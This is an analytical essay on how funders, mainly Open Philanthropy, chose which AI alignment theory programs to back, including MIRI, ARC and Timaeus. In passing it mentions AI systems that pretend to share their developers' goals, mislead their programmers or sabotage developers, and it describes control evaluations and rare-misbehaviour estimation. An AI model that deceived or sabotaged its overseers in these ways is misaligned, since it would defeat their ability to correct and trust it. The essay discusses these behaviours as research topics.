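In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the early renewal and the increase largely to two developments. First, a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since its previous grant to MIRI, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement.

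Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after the review, because of its advisors' opinions and arguments on balance, and Dewey remained sceptical too. But it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a chance matters a lot to a funder that accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. If a success would be worth a hundred times the grant, for example, raising its probability from 1% to 3% triples the expected return, even though the program will still almost certainly fail.

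The 2017 grant is the clearest case in MIRI's history of the explanations disagreeing. The explanation based on closeness to deep learning predicted no increase, because the admired result had nothing to do with neural networks. Open Philanthropy had hoped that the machine-learning agenda might improve MIRI's research, but did not include it among the reasons for the increase. The explanation based on track record did predict the grant, this time from past results as well as reputation. However, Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally give a comparable sum because of such a review alone. MIRI's existing points in its favour also mattered.

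The judges' backgrounds also mattered, but in an unexpected way. The enthusiast came from machine learning, so training in that field did not prevent people from appreciating agent foundations. Open Philanthropy still could not settle the quality of the mathematics on its own and relied on someone whose judgement it trusted. An outsider scoring MIRI before the grant would have missed this, because the review was private. Interpretability and milestones again did not help predict the outcome, and neither did timing, meaning whether donors had become richer. The worry about signalling involves a different kind of timing, the number of other grants the funder has already made, which none of the six explanations includes.

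### The committee grants of 2019 and 2020

A new committee set the amounts of the next two grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, it consisted of staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations. Its members read and discussed materials from each organisation, then voted on how to divide a set budget, and each grant was the average of their votes. MIRI competed for this budget with other large grantees in the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and not with other programs in alignment theory.

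The committee's first award came on top of the 2017 grant, which was still providing $1.25 million a year (MIRI, 2019). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019. In 2020 BERI gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, while Open Philanthropy made a new two-year award of $7.7 million, almost three times its 2019 award. A general rise in enthusiasm for MIRI is therefore a poor explanation for Open Philanthropy's larger award, unless BERI cut back because Open Philanthropy was giving more.

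Open Philanthropy offered no new argument about the research in 2020. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before and cited the committee to explain the amount. The $7.7 million was an average of the members' votes, so it doesn't show how much they agreed. It would have been the same if half of them had voted for nothing and the other half for $15.4 million.

Part of the growth in Open Philanthropy's support came from MIRI's expansion. In 2016 the grant covered about a quarter of a budget of roughly $2 million. MIRI calculated that the 2020 award and the rest of the 2019 award would provide $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its predicted budgets, which implies budgets of about $7.3 million a year. Annual support had grown nearly ninefold, while MIRI's budget had grown between three and four times and Open Philanthropy's share of it by a factor of 2.4. The share is probably the better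 measure of Open Philanthropy's confidence, although MIRI could plan such large budgets partly because it expected Open Philanthropy to help pay for them.

Of the six explanations, track record fits these two grants best, particularly reputation within effective altruism. But the committee may have valued shared goals more than reputation, and none of the six covers shared goals separately. The explanation based on closeness to deep learning predicted that the grant would shrink, but it grew. The published reasons include neither interpretability nor milestones. The technical-background explanation remains untested because the committee included both staff and outside advisors, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes. More plentiful money may have helped a little in 2020, when Ben Delo's $1.46 million equaled 29% of the increase. But Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership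 with Delo, and other funders covered his share without changing the size of MIRI's grant.

The 2020 award is the last one in the table, but the lack of a renewal should not be counted as a judgement on agent foundations. The award's two years would have ended in early 2022, and Open Philanthropy closed the committee that February and handed its work to two of its teams. The timing suggests a link, but Open Philanthropy's account of the closure does not mention MIRI. It is unclear whether MIRI applied again, whether it was refused, or exactly when the last payment arrived. MIRI later moved away from theory, towards policy and public communication, but this could have been either a cause or a result of losing the funding.

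### How far to trust the published reasons

The people who made these decisions reviewed the explanations but did not write them. Investigators reviewed the 2016 account, which someone else at Open Philanthropy wrote, and committee members reviewed the short pages for 2019 and 2020. MIRI's staff also read all three before publication. Each explanation is therefore a summary that the decision-makers and MIRI were willing to accept, and it may differ from what persuaded the decision-makers.

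Open Philanthropy was also writing for other donors, who it knew would take its opinion as guidance, and it chose even the size of the 2016 grant partly for the message it would send. Its criticisms of MIRI stopped donors from taking the grant as an endorsement. This weakens the usual reason for trusting a funder's criticisms more than its compliments, which is that a funder has little to gain from insulting a group it is paying. Open Philanthropy later acknowledged that donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

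Open Philanthropy also didn't say how much of the $500,000 it gave in 2016 was for early work on the alignment problem, how much was for the chance that the advisors were wrong, and how much was to thank MIRI for taking part in the review. Without one of those reasons, the grant might have been $400,000 or nothing.

Conditions that a funder sets in advance are more useful, because outsiders can compare them with what it does later. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. It would then probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that the research was relevant, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or another kind of benefit. The 2017 review may have met part of this, although it addressed the quality of the mathematics more than its relevance. The pages for 2019 and 2020 report no such reassessment, yet the grants grew. By then,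 the amount probably depended less than the 2016 account suggests on whether MIRI's mathematics would apply to real AI systems.

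## Closeness to deep learning and fit with interpretability

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant to MIRI partly because its advisors thought agent foundations was unlikely to help with deep learning. Closeness to deep learning is therefore the obvious explanation to test against other funding decisions. Fit with interpretability is the hardest alternative to separate from it because programs tend to rate similarly on both, as MIRI and Timaeus did. The two explanations make different predictions only for theory about networks that doesn't explain what happens inside them, and for interpretability work that funders are reluctant to support.

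### Dewey's case against agent foundations

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, explained his doubts about agent foundations in a 2017 essay. He focused on what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This research, which includes logical induction, tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, leaving efficiency for later. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the essay and a reply by Nate Soares as snapshots of its discussions with other safety groups.

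As Dewey understood it, MIRI's argument starts from the worry that people won't be able to correct an AI system once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic, so they should work out the account first. Dewey agreed with much of this, shared most of MIRI's complaints about existing formal theories, and thought people should be very worried about any advanced system whose workings nobody could describe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of description would fit the systems people were going to build.

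He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest thing was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. If such theories were going to help with advanced AI, he expected some to be helping with current AI already, especially if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled current systems.

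Dewey tentatively put the chance that agent foundations work would apply to advanced AI at 25%. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017. He lowered the figure to about 20% because few AI researchers supported the work, and then to about 10% because another approach looked more promising. That approach, which he took largely from Paul Christiano, was to train systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that humans approve of. If it succeeded, agent foundations would have little to add.

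Most of Dewey's doubt was about closeness to deep learning. The lack of support among AI researchers partly reflects closeness too, since he expected them to take more interest in work that applied to systems like theirs. He considered whether they were ignoring MIRI for social reasons, because it worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed that philosophers had neglected its decision theory for reasons like these. But the few philosophers he knew to have seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, while the advisors who had looked hardest at the agent design work did not think well of that work.

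Dewey thought a 10% chance of being very useful was enough reason for some of this work to continue. Few other funders were likely to support it, and MIRI could use money immediately, whereas most technical safety grants also took a lot of staff time. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's early grants to come from drawing machine-learning researchers into safety, and agent foundations attracted few of them. He concluded that MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

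The large renewal that October conflicts with Dewey's argument less than it seems. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives a planned budget of $2.1 to $2.5 million for the year. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget with the new grant. A funder could pay that much just to keep MIRI at the size Dewey thought right, but his argument gave no reason for so large an increase.

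### The replies

Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasoning decently but wanted to correct the impression that MIRI expected any flaw to be fatal. He was worried about mistakes that are easy to avoid at the beginning and very hard to undo, and compared them to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

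Soares argued that AIXI was a poor test of whether theory can be applied, because it had little influence for a specific reason: it combined ideas the field already used. He saw Turing, Shannon and Bayes as better precedents, since later engineers used their basic theories to choose tools and judge whether they were making progress. He thought a good theory of reasoning about unproven mathematical facts could help as Bayesian theory already helps machine learning, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle uncertainty about both mathematical and empirical facts.

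Dewey asked which failures the work would prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had many in mind, such as a system that learns to mislead its programmers, but that no piece of theory matched a single failure. Better theory should help with many of them at once by making the first advanced systems easier to understand.

According to this reply, agent foundations is far from deep learning, but the distance doesn't matter much. That could be right, but it gives a funder very little to check in the meantime. The objection that Altair's critic later raised against a similar list also applies to these precedents, and Dewey complained that agent design had not yet produced anything comparable.

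### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Eight years later, Open Philanthropy's public call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), gave a much fuller picture of its preferences. It offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. The call covered 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites and warned that applications in three would face a high bar. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million.

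Two of the 21 areas made up a mainly theoretical group called "Trust from first principles". The reasoning behind it is much like MIRI's. People trust nuclear power plants because engineers have tested theories of how they work, and the safety methods that suit near-human AI may fail once a system can outwit its overseers. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted a more principled theory of how AI systems behave, but one about neural networks.

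One of the two areas was the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one solution when many others would fit the data equally well. These biases matter for safety because two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. A theorist might try to work out, for example, how likely training is to produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

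In its guide for applicants, the *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy says theorists should avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and should check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. The staff also wanted regular experiments, first on small models and then on language models as early as possible. They thought experiments were usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about current language models. They wanted theory for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as what a model would do across every possible input.

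The suggested projects include singular learning theory, the basis of Timaeus's program, but as an idealisation to compare with real deep learning. To count as close to deep learning in this call, a theorem about neural networks also had to hold for trained networks.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for research on the nature of agency, which is the core of agent foundations. Its main questions are how to identify an agent, which kinds of mind remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI system would keep its goals separate from its beliefs. Open Philanthropy described progress as historically very difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems". It partly excused this because the researchers were interested in powerful systems that did not exist yet, but it preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

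However, the explicit warning to applicants gave different reasons: the topic had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the staff might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Distance from real systems may have mattered mainly because it left theorists with no way to find their mistakes.

### Estimating rare misbehaviour

The other theoretical area was a favourite, especially for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It concerns behaviour too rare to find by testing.

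Suppose a language model does something disastrous on one input in a billion. A tester who draws inputs at random needs about a billion of them to expect to see it once. If p is the probability on each input, the chance of seeing nothing in N tries is (1 − p)^N, which is about 37% for a billion tries and 5% for three billion. A test of a million inputs would miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time, yet a model that answered a billion similar requests a day would misbehave about once a day. The rate could be higher after release, because the inputs people send may differ from the ones in the test.

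Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton turned this into a mathematical problem. Given a model and the exact distribution of its inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that its output has a certain property, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

One method is importance sampling, in which the tester draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the oversampling. If the dangerous inputs become a million times more common, the behaviour appears about once in a thousand tries, and each appearance counts for a millionth as much. But the tester has to know roughly which inputs are dangerous. If the behaviour needs a strange combination of circumstances, it may never appear in the sample, in which case the estimate will be zero.

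Open Philanthropy was more excited about activation extrapolation, which may work even when nobody can find a bad input. A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. A researcher can record them for a manageable number of ordinary inputs, describe how they vary, and calculate how often that variation would lead to the bad output.

In a very simple case, the model misbehaves whenever one internal number passes a threshold, and that number follows a bell curve. Ten thousand samples are plenty to estimate the curve's average and spread. The largest sample will usually lie about four standard deviations above the average. If the threshold is six standard deviations above it, the researcher can calculate that the probability of misbehaviour is about one in a billion without ever seeing it happen.

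The calculation depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the true spread were a tenth larger than the researcher thought, the probability would be about 25 times higher. Real activations may not even follow a bell curve. Open Philanthropy therefore encouraged researchers to first test their methods on events just common enough to count by brute force, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer.

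This theoretical work stays very close to deep learning and came out of ARC's program, yet seven months after applications closed, Open Philanthropy had not listed a new grant to ARC. ARC may not have applied, and grant listings can lag behind decisions.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The earlier scoring rules apply to topics as well as programs. The scores below are again illustrative. Control evaluations, in the second row, test whether a system of safeguards would stop an AI trying to sabotage its developers.

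| Topic in the 2025 call | Closeness to deep learning | Interpretability fit | Open Philanthropy's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical applications of interpretability | 2 | 2 | Favourite |
| Control evaluations | 2 | 0 | Favourite |
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | 2 | 1 | Favourite, especially for strong theorists |
| Inductive biases | 2 | 0 or 1 | Welcome if the claims hold for real networks |
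| Interpretability benchmarks | 2 | 2 | Welcome |
| More transparent architectures | 1 or 2 | 2 | High bar |
| Nature of agency | 0 | 0 | High bar |

The last row doesn't separate the explanations, since both predict a high bar for agency research. Work on inductive biases separates them better, because a theory of why networks generalise well can be entirely about deep learning without explaining the inside of any particular network. Open Philanthropy hoped that some of this work would lead to new interpretability methods, but it also wanted theories of generalisation for their own sake, which closeness to deep learning explains better than interpretability fit does.

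Research on rare misbehaviour supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A method for estimating rare misbehaviour has to use the network's internals, and Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in applying progress in interpretability to the problem. But the aim of the whole theoretical group was to get the safety benefits of interpretability without anyone needing to understand a model in full detail. A funder that wanted theory only to support its interpretability grants would have little reason to make this a favourite topic.

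Interpretability was also not especially favoured within the call. Model transparency was the largest group, with seven areas, but only one of them was a favourite, compared with seven of the other fourteen. That one was for work on practical applications, because researchers had found few cases in which interpretability methods beat methods that ignore a model's internals. These counts don't show where the money went, though, and the seven transparency areas could have received a lot of it.

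Research on more transparent architectures is the strongest counterexample to the idea that fit with interpretability explains funding. It aims to design language models that are easier to understand from the start. Interpretability also aims to make models understandable, yet this research got the same warning as agency research, including the phrase about intellectual appeal and tractability.

Closeness to deep learning does not easily explain the warning either, because these architectures are still neural networks. Applicants had to plan on eventually building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model. The explanation might still work if closeness means similarity to the networks that AI companies use. Open Philanthropy noted that findings are more likely to carry over from an architecture that resembles the leading models. But it was willing to consider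 much less similar designs, and it gave tractability and its own lack of expertise as the reasons for caution.

The third high-bar area, completely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, carried a similar warning about lack of progress and expertise. Of the 21 areas, 19 centred on trained networks, and only one of those faced a high bar, compared with both of the remaining areas. Closeness to deep learning is therefore a good guide to what Open Philanthropy treated as an ordinary request, although two areas are very few to generalise from. It does not help predict which of the 19 became favourites.

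The call is also evidence about one funder's intentions. Its staff acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas they knew. ARIA and AISI have both funded mathematics much further from trained networks.

### Were large funders leaving both fields?

Kidd (2024) wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the typical large AI safety funders had been moving away from interpretability as well as agent foundations. He thought they had turned towards applied research, or towards basic research with a use in policy, such as testing what models can do. He was explaining a $25,000 grant he had made through Manifund. Kidd runs MATS, which trains alignment researchers, so he had good reason to follow what funders wanted, but he named no funders and gave no figures.

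If he was right that funders were leaving interpretability, neither explanation accounts for it well, because interpretability is close to deep learning and fits an interpretability portfolio. Immediate usefulness would be a better explanation.

Kidd's remark, published on 15 September 2024, held up poorly as a forecast about interpretability. Four months after it appeared, Open Philanthropy made its two grants to Timaeus, and its 2025 call then invited proposals in seven areas of model transparency. The Resolution grant of 2026 showed that the funder was not avoiding people who had worked on interpretability.

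It may still have been accurate about the months before he wrote it. When a budget is growing, spending on a field can also rise while its share falls. If a funder cut interpretability from 30% of a $40 million budget to 15% of a $140 million one, its spending on the field would rise from $12 million to $21 million. Researchers competing for that money might notice the falling share even as the total went up.

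The 2025 call supports his point about applied research. Open Philanthropy wanted interpretability research that focused more on results. Its favourite topic was the one with a practical test, and it wanted researchers looking for the concepts inside networks to try alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool. The remark held up better for agent foundations, since Open Philanthropy set a high bar for agency research the following year. SFF, which made a matching pledge to PIBBSS, remained an exception.

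### Do researchers follow the money?

Even a perfect correlation between a program's closeness to deep learning and its funding would not show which caused the other. Funders might prefer theory about neural networks, or theorists might move towards neural networks because they expect funding there.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid the high-bar topics and ideally choose a favourite. A mathematician with one idea about agency and another about rare misbehaviour would have had good reason to submit the second. Anyone who later looked at the proposals would see a theorist working close to deep learning and might never learn about the idea about agency.

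Kidd had a similar worry about PIBBSS. He thought it might be moving from unusual basic research to mainstream interpretability. That could bring in more funding, but he thought it would be a mistake because few other places supported strange ideas. The possibility of more funding seems to conflict with his remark that large funders were leaving interpretability, but both could be true if interpretability was still easier to fund than the work PIBBSS would be giving up.

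PIBBSS's leaders gave other reasons in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Nora Ammann, who had led it until that June, wrote that her thinking had been changing since the summer of 2023. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with the research PIBBSS had produced. She had seen many intriguing theories lead to nothing useful because experiments weren't guiding them. She still wanted research that began with theory, and favoured giving roughly 10 to 15% of fellowship places to people doing experimental machine learning. Above 20%, she would begin to worry that PIBBSS was losing its character.

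Lucas Teixeira, the research director, regarded current networks as imperfect but useful stand-ins for the systems that worry people. He preferred quick experiments to the traditional route from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work that way. Teixeira answered that Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the industrial advances around them. He also said PIBBSS should support some work that did not suit his taste, especially after MIRI's move away from research.

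These research reasons are believable, and Ammann dated hers to a year before Kidd's grant. But people who run an organisation that needs donations would be unlikely to tell a donor that they had changed direction for the money. The explanation could also hold without anyone being insincere. If researchers who find experiments persuasive are more likely to get funding, they are also more likely to stay in the field and argue that experiments matter.

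MIRI's machine-learning agenda makes a better test because its beginning and end are both documented. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half its team would spend most of the next year or more on the agenda. The team chose eight problems. In one, a classifier is trained on images that show tanks only on cloudy days and empty scenes only on sunny days. Given an image of a tank on a sunny day, it should detect that its training data leave the answer open and refer the case to a person. In another, a system that writes stories must also produce a report that would help a person judge them, for instance by revealing plagiarism.

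MIRI said that impressive progress in deep learning had led it to ask what would happen if similar methods produced human-level AI. The slides *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) list the assumptions that future systems might substantially resemble current ones and might arrive soon. MIRI also expected the new problems to make collaboration with machine-learning researchers easier, but it didn't mention funding.

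The timing is still suggestive, because Open Philanthropy was assessing MIRI around then and awarded it a first grant a few months later. In its announcement, MIRI also thanks Christiano for helping to seed many of the ideas, and Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for valuable discussion. All four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisors for the review. But a funder's advisors can influence a research agenda just through interesting conversation, and grant dates and amounts can't distinguish that from the influence of money.

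MIRI didn't have an especially strong financial reason to make the change, though. Open Philanthropy thought it might judge the new agenda more favourably than the old one, but suspected that MIRI would have less of an advantage in work that overlapped with ordinary machine learning. Moving closer to deep learning makes a program more relevant but brings it much more competition. The first grant did not require MIRI to give up agent foundations, and MIRI (2016) said it would support both agendas.

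The agenda then faded just before Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI at a much higher level in October 2017. By July, Jessica Taylor, who led the work, and Patrick LaVictoire had left, according to a MIRI newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute (2017). MIRI later said it had reduced its effort on the agenda, which had so far looked less tractable than its other research. This timing makes it less likely that MIRI had adopted the agenda to please Open Philanthropy.

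Changes in staff explain the agenda better. Soares had described the split in MIRI's research as a natural result of hiring people with their own views of the problem, and the work shrank when some of those people left. MIRI's beliefs about AI had, if anything, moved in the opposite direction, since in April 2017 it was giving more weight than before to the possibility that human-level AI would come soon and share features with current machine learning.

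MIRI also began research in 2017 that relied much more on programming and experiments, which complicates this explanation. It kept many of the results private, so outsiders can't tell how close the work was to deep learning. Open Philanthropy didn't cite this research as a reason for the renewal, but it expected the grant to pay for research engineers as well as researchers. MIRI may therefore have been moving towards experiments even as it dropped the agenda with machine learning in its name.

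MIRI also had unusual freedom to choose its work. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42% of the donations came in cryptocurrency, during a boom unrelated to Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's mathematics, and Open Philanthropy itself gave only about 21%. A small program with one likely funder would have found it much harder to drop the work that funder hoped to see.

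## The founders' track record

MIRI could drop a research agenda in 2017 partly because many of its donors would fund whatever its staff chose to work on. Such donors back people more than a topic. According to the track record explanation, large funders do much the same.

### What a funder might know about a founder

Past results leave the clearest evidence because they are dated. Anyone weighing these explanations can list what a founder had published before a grant and find out who had used it. If past results matter most to funders, a founder who has them should be able to get money from funders who don't know them.

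Reputation is what people believe about a founder without having checked the work. If it matters most to funders, we would expect a new program to get money before it has produced anything, probably from several funders at once.

The scoring rules measure personal standing by a founder's posts, since anyone can look those up. But a founder can also have standing with one funder because its staff know them. Signs of this include advisory roles, former jobs, joint papers and any conflicts of interest the funder discloses. If acquaintance matters most, we would expect the funder whose staff know the founder to pay, and other funders to treat the founder like any other applicant.

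These advantages are hard to separate in practice, because good results make a researcher well known and funders then ask well-known researchers for advice. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had all three.

### What ARC set out to do

In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) described ARC as a new non-profit researching intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. A year later, Open Philanthropy described ARC's aim as finding strategies that companies could adopt immediately and still use on later machine-learning systems. ARC therefore intended its work to apply to neural networks from early on, although its theorists worked mostly on paper.

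The plan has since become more specific. ARC's theorists want to explain what a network does on its training data by deriving the behaviour from the network's arithmetic. They would use this mechanistic explanation to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, for instance whether it gives truthful answers only when it seems to be in training. They would then build those predictions into a better loss function, so that training could penalise a network for behaving well for the wrong reasons.

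ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has an explanation, which is roughly what mathematicians and physicists expect of surprising patterns in their fields. The second, much riskier assumption is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds the behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, and ARC hopes a similar search can find the explanation. If explanations become much harder to find as networks grow, the plan will fail even if every explanation exists.

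ARC is testing these ideas on small estimation problems, such as finding the average output of a simple network over all its possible inputs. A researcher can estimate this average by running the network on random inputs. If the outputs typically vary by about 1, 10,000 runs give an error of about 0.01, and halving that error takes 40,000 runs. The researcher can instead calculate how averages and spreads change from one layer to the next, without running the network on any inputs.

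The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants calculations made without sampling to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC reports on its blog that it has fairly general methods for one family of problems. It has also started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for networks with random weights.

### The grants of 2022

Christiano's best-known earlier result was in deep learning. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and led the research for the paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (METR, *Paul Christiano*). In that method, people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, a second network learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and the system learns to produce attempts that the second network rates highly. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

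On the scale used earlier, he would score 2 for past results and 2 for reputation. Read literally, the rule for personal standing gives him 0, because he had left OpenAI to run ARC full-time. It would make more sense to count a founder's most recent outside post, which would give him a 2.

He had also known Open Philanthropy's staff since at least 2016, when he was one of its technical advisors and reviewed MIRI's work. It is unclear whether he was still advising them in 2022.

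Open Philanthropy gave very short reasons for its two grants to ARC. For the $265,000 grant in March 2022, it described ARC's aim in a sentence and noted that the grant fell within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It did the same for the $1.25 million grant in November 2022, describing ARC's focus as techniques that could work in existing machine-learning systems and scale up to future ones. Both grants were for general support. Neither grant page includes any milestones or mentions Christiano, his results or any conflict of interest.

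Open Philanthropy acknowledged such connections elsewhere. When it gave Daniel Dewey $175,000 for his own work on alignment, it identified him as its former program officer for AI risk. In 2016 it had favoured MIRI's newer papers partly because Christiano might have worked on the older ones. An advisor has a looser tie than a former employee, so Open Philanthropy may have seen nothing to disclose about ARC. The pages also don't show who investigated the grants, or whether anyone who knew Christiano well stayed out of the decision.

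The short explanations are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy already trusted the founder and so had less to explain, since the page for Dewey's grant is just as short. Open Philanthropy said only that ARC's research applied to existing machine learning, which, taken at face value, supports the closeness explanation. We can't separate the two explanations using these grants, because a famous founder was proposing work relevant to deep learning.

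Neither explanation fits the grant amounts well. Christiano had better academic results than MIRI and a closer relationship with the people assessing alignment research, and his topic was closer to deep learning. Yet Open Philanthropy's two grants to his organisation, ARC, total about $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of what it gave MIRI. ARC was young and may have asked for less.

The November grant was also exactly the size of the FTX grant that ARC decided to return. ARC said then that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy may have been one of them, in which case the amount reflects what ARC had lost more than how highly anyone rated its work. But neither organisation has linked the two sums, and the match may be a coincidence.

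### ARC without its founder

A change of leadership is a better test. If funders were backing Christiano himself, support for ARC should have weakened when he left, even though the research stayed much the same.

He left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Jacob Hilton took over as executive director. Hilton had also worked at OpenAI, and his doctorate was in set theory, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. He was a credible successor but much less well known.

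The theoretical work continued. In 2025 an ARC researcher wrote on the organization's blog that conceptual and theoretical progress was faster than at any time since their first internship there in 2022. The estimation contest followed in 2026.

Open Philanthropy's two-year award to ARC in November 2022 would have run out around November 2024, and a year later Open Philanthropy still listed no new grant. As the track record explanation predicts, the listed support ended after the founder left. But ARC had other money and may not have asked Open Philanthropy for more.

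ARC's total assets fell by about half in 2024, to $3.7 million, according to Grantable, which compiles tax filings. Most of the fall probably came from a $4.5 million grant that ARC made that year, possibly to METR, the testing group it had spun off. The remaining assets were more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's two listed grants, so other donors must have given ARC a substantial amount.

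These reserves also weaken the test, because ARC could have paid for its theoretical research in 2025 with donations it received while Christiano was in charge. The continued research therefore doesn't show that any funder was willing to back ARC without him. A clean test would need the dates of ARC's other donations.

Christiano also did not leave ARC completely. ARC's blog lists him as a collaborator on research published after the 2025 progress report, when Hilton was running the organisation. A donor who cared mainly about Christiano's ideas could reasonably have believed that ARC still had access to them.

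Christiano has since returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which by September 2026 listed him as executive director and president, and Hilton as one of its four other full-time researchers. That month he also joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). His standing is therefore probably higher than when he left, so the track record explanation now predicts new money for ARC. But Coefficient Giving's budget is growing so quickly that a new grant would prove little by itself. Stronger evidence would be ARC's funding growing much faster than that of similar programs whose leaders hadn't changed.

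### Founders who fit badly

MIRI's case suggests that reputation and acquaintance are not enough. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years before the 2016 review, and Open Philanthropy says those conversations contributed to its decision to make AI risk a focus area. MIRI had also given substantial early support to two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Probably few applicants have been so familiar to a funder or done so much to shape its interests. MIRI still did not get the larger grant, because the reviewers had doubts about its results and their relevance.

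MIRI's reputation also counted against it. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers dismissive of alignment or reluctant to work on it. MIRI's reputation was high among people already worried about AI and low among many of the researchers whom Open Philanthropy wanted to attract. It would be better to record a separate reputation score for each audience, because a single score hides this difference.

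Reputation helped MIRI get some money in 2016, but not all it wanted. Open Philanthropy explained that it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as that of the strong academics who would get similar sums, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

Timaeus also fits this explanation poorly, but for the opposite reason. The people running it were early in their careers, and it had no results of its own when Manifund's regrantors gave it its first grant, shortly before it launched. Daniel Murfet's university position might explain that grant. A regrantor who couldn't follow singular learning theory could at least be fairly confident that an established mathematician had not made elementary mistakes in it.

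But Murfet's position was much weaker evidence that the theory would make AI systems safer. It also doesn't explain why mathematicians with equally good positions in other fields didn't get similar funding for their own theories. That may be because very few of them applied. The topic probably mattered too, but Timaeus always had both Murfet and singular learning theory, so we can't tell from its grants how much each contributed.

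Coefficient Giving's grant to Jacob Tsimerman is the strongest evidence that a founder's personal standing influences funders, since his Fields Medal was for pure mathematics and he had no established alignment program to continue. However, his institute aims to attract leading mathematicians, and a famous mathematician is unusually well suited to recruiting them. His standing was therefore part of what the funder was paying for, which might not be true of a grant to prove theorems.

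### What happens to applicants who narrowly miss a grant

Timaeus's funding grew about elevenfold in less than eighteen months. Funders may have seen good results and paid for more, or each grant may have made the next one easier to get, whatever the results. Sociologists call the second process the Matthew effect. It is hard to detect because people who win early grants may be better researchers.

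Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found a way around this by studying the Dutch national research council, which gives €250,000 grants to scientists who recently finished a doctorate. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a cut-off wins a grant. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so which of them win is close to chance. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

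Among applicants one or two places below the funding line, 10% later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 26% of those one or two places above it. There was no such jump between neighbouring applicants elsewhere in the ranking. Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much as the narrow losers from four major grant competitions over eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% against 19%).

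Better research doesn't seem to explain the gap. Bol and colleagues compared publications, citations and a standard index that combines the two. After the first competition, applicants just above the funding line did not do markedly better on any of these measures than applicants just below it. The winners may have written better later proposals because the grant gave them more time, or reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier win.

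Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant (40%, compared with 59% of narrow winners), and this was not because they had left academia or moved abroad. Among applicants, about 25% of narrow losers (10 ÷ 40) and about 44% of narrow winners (26 ÷ 59) succeeded.

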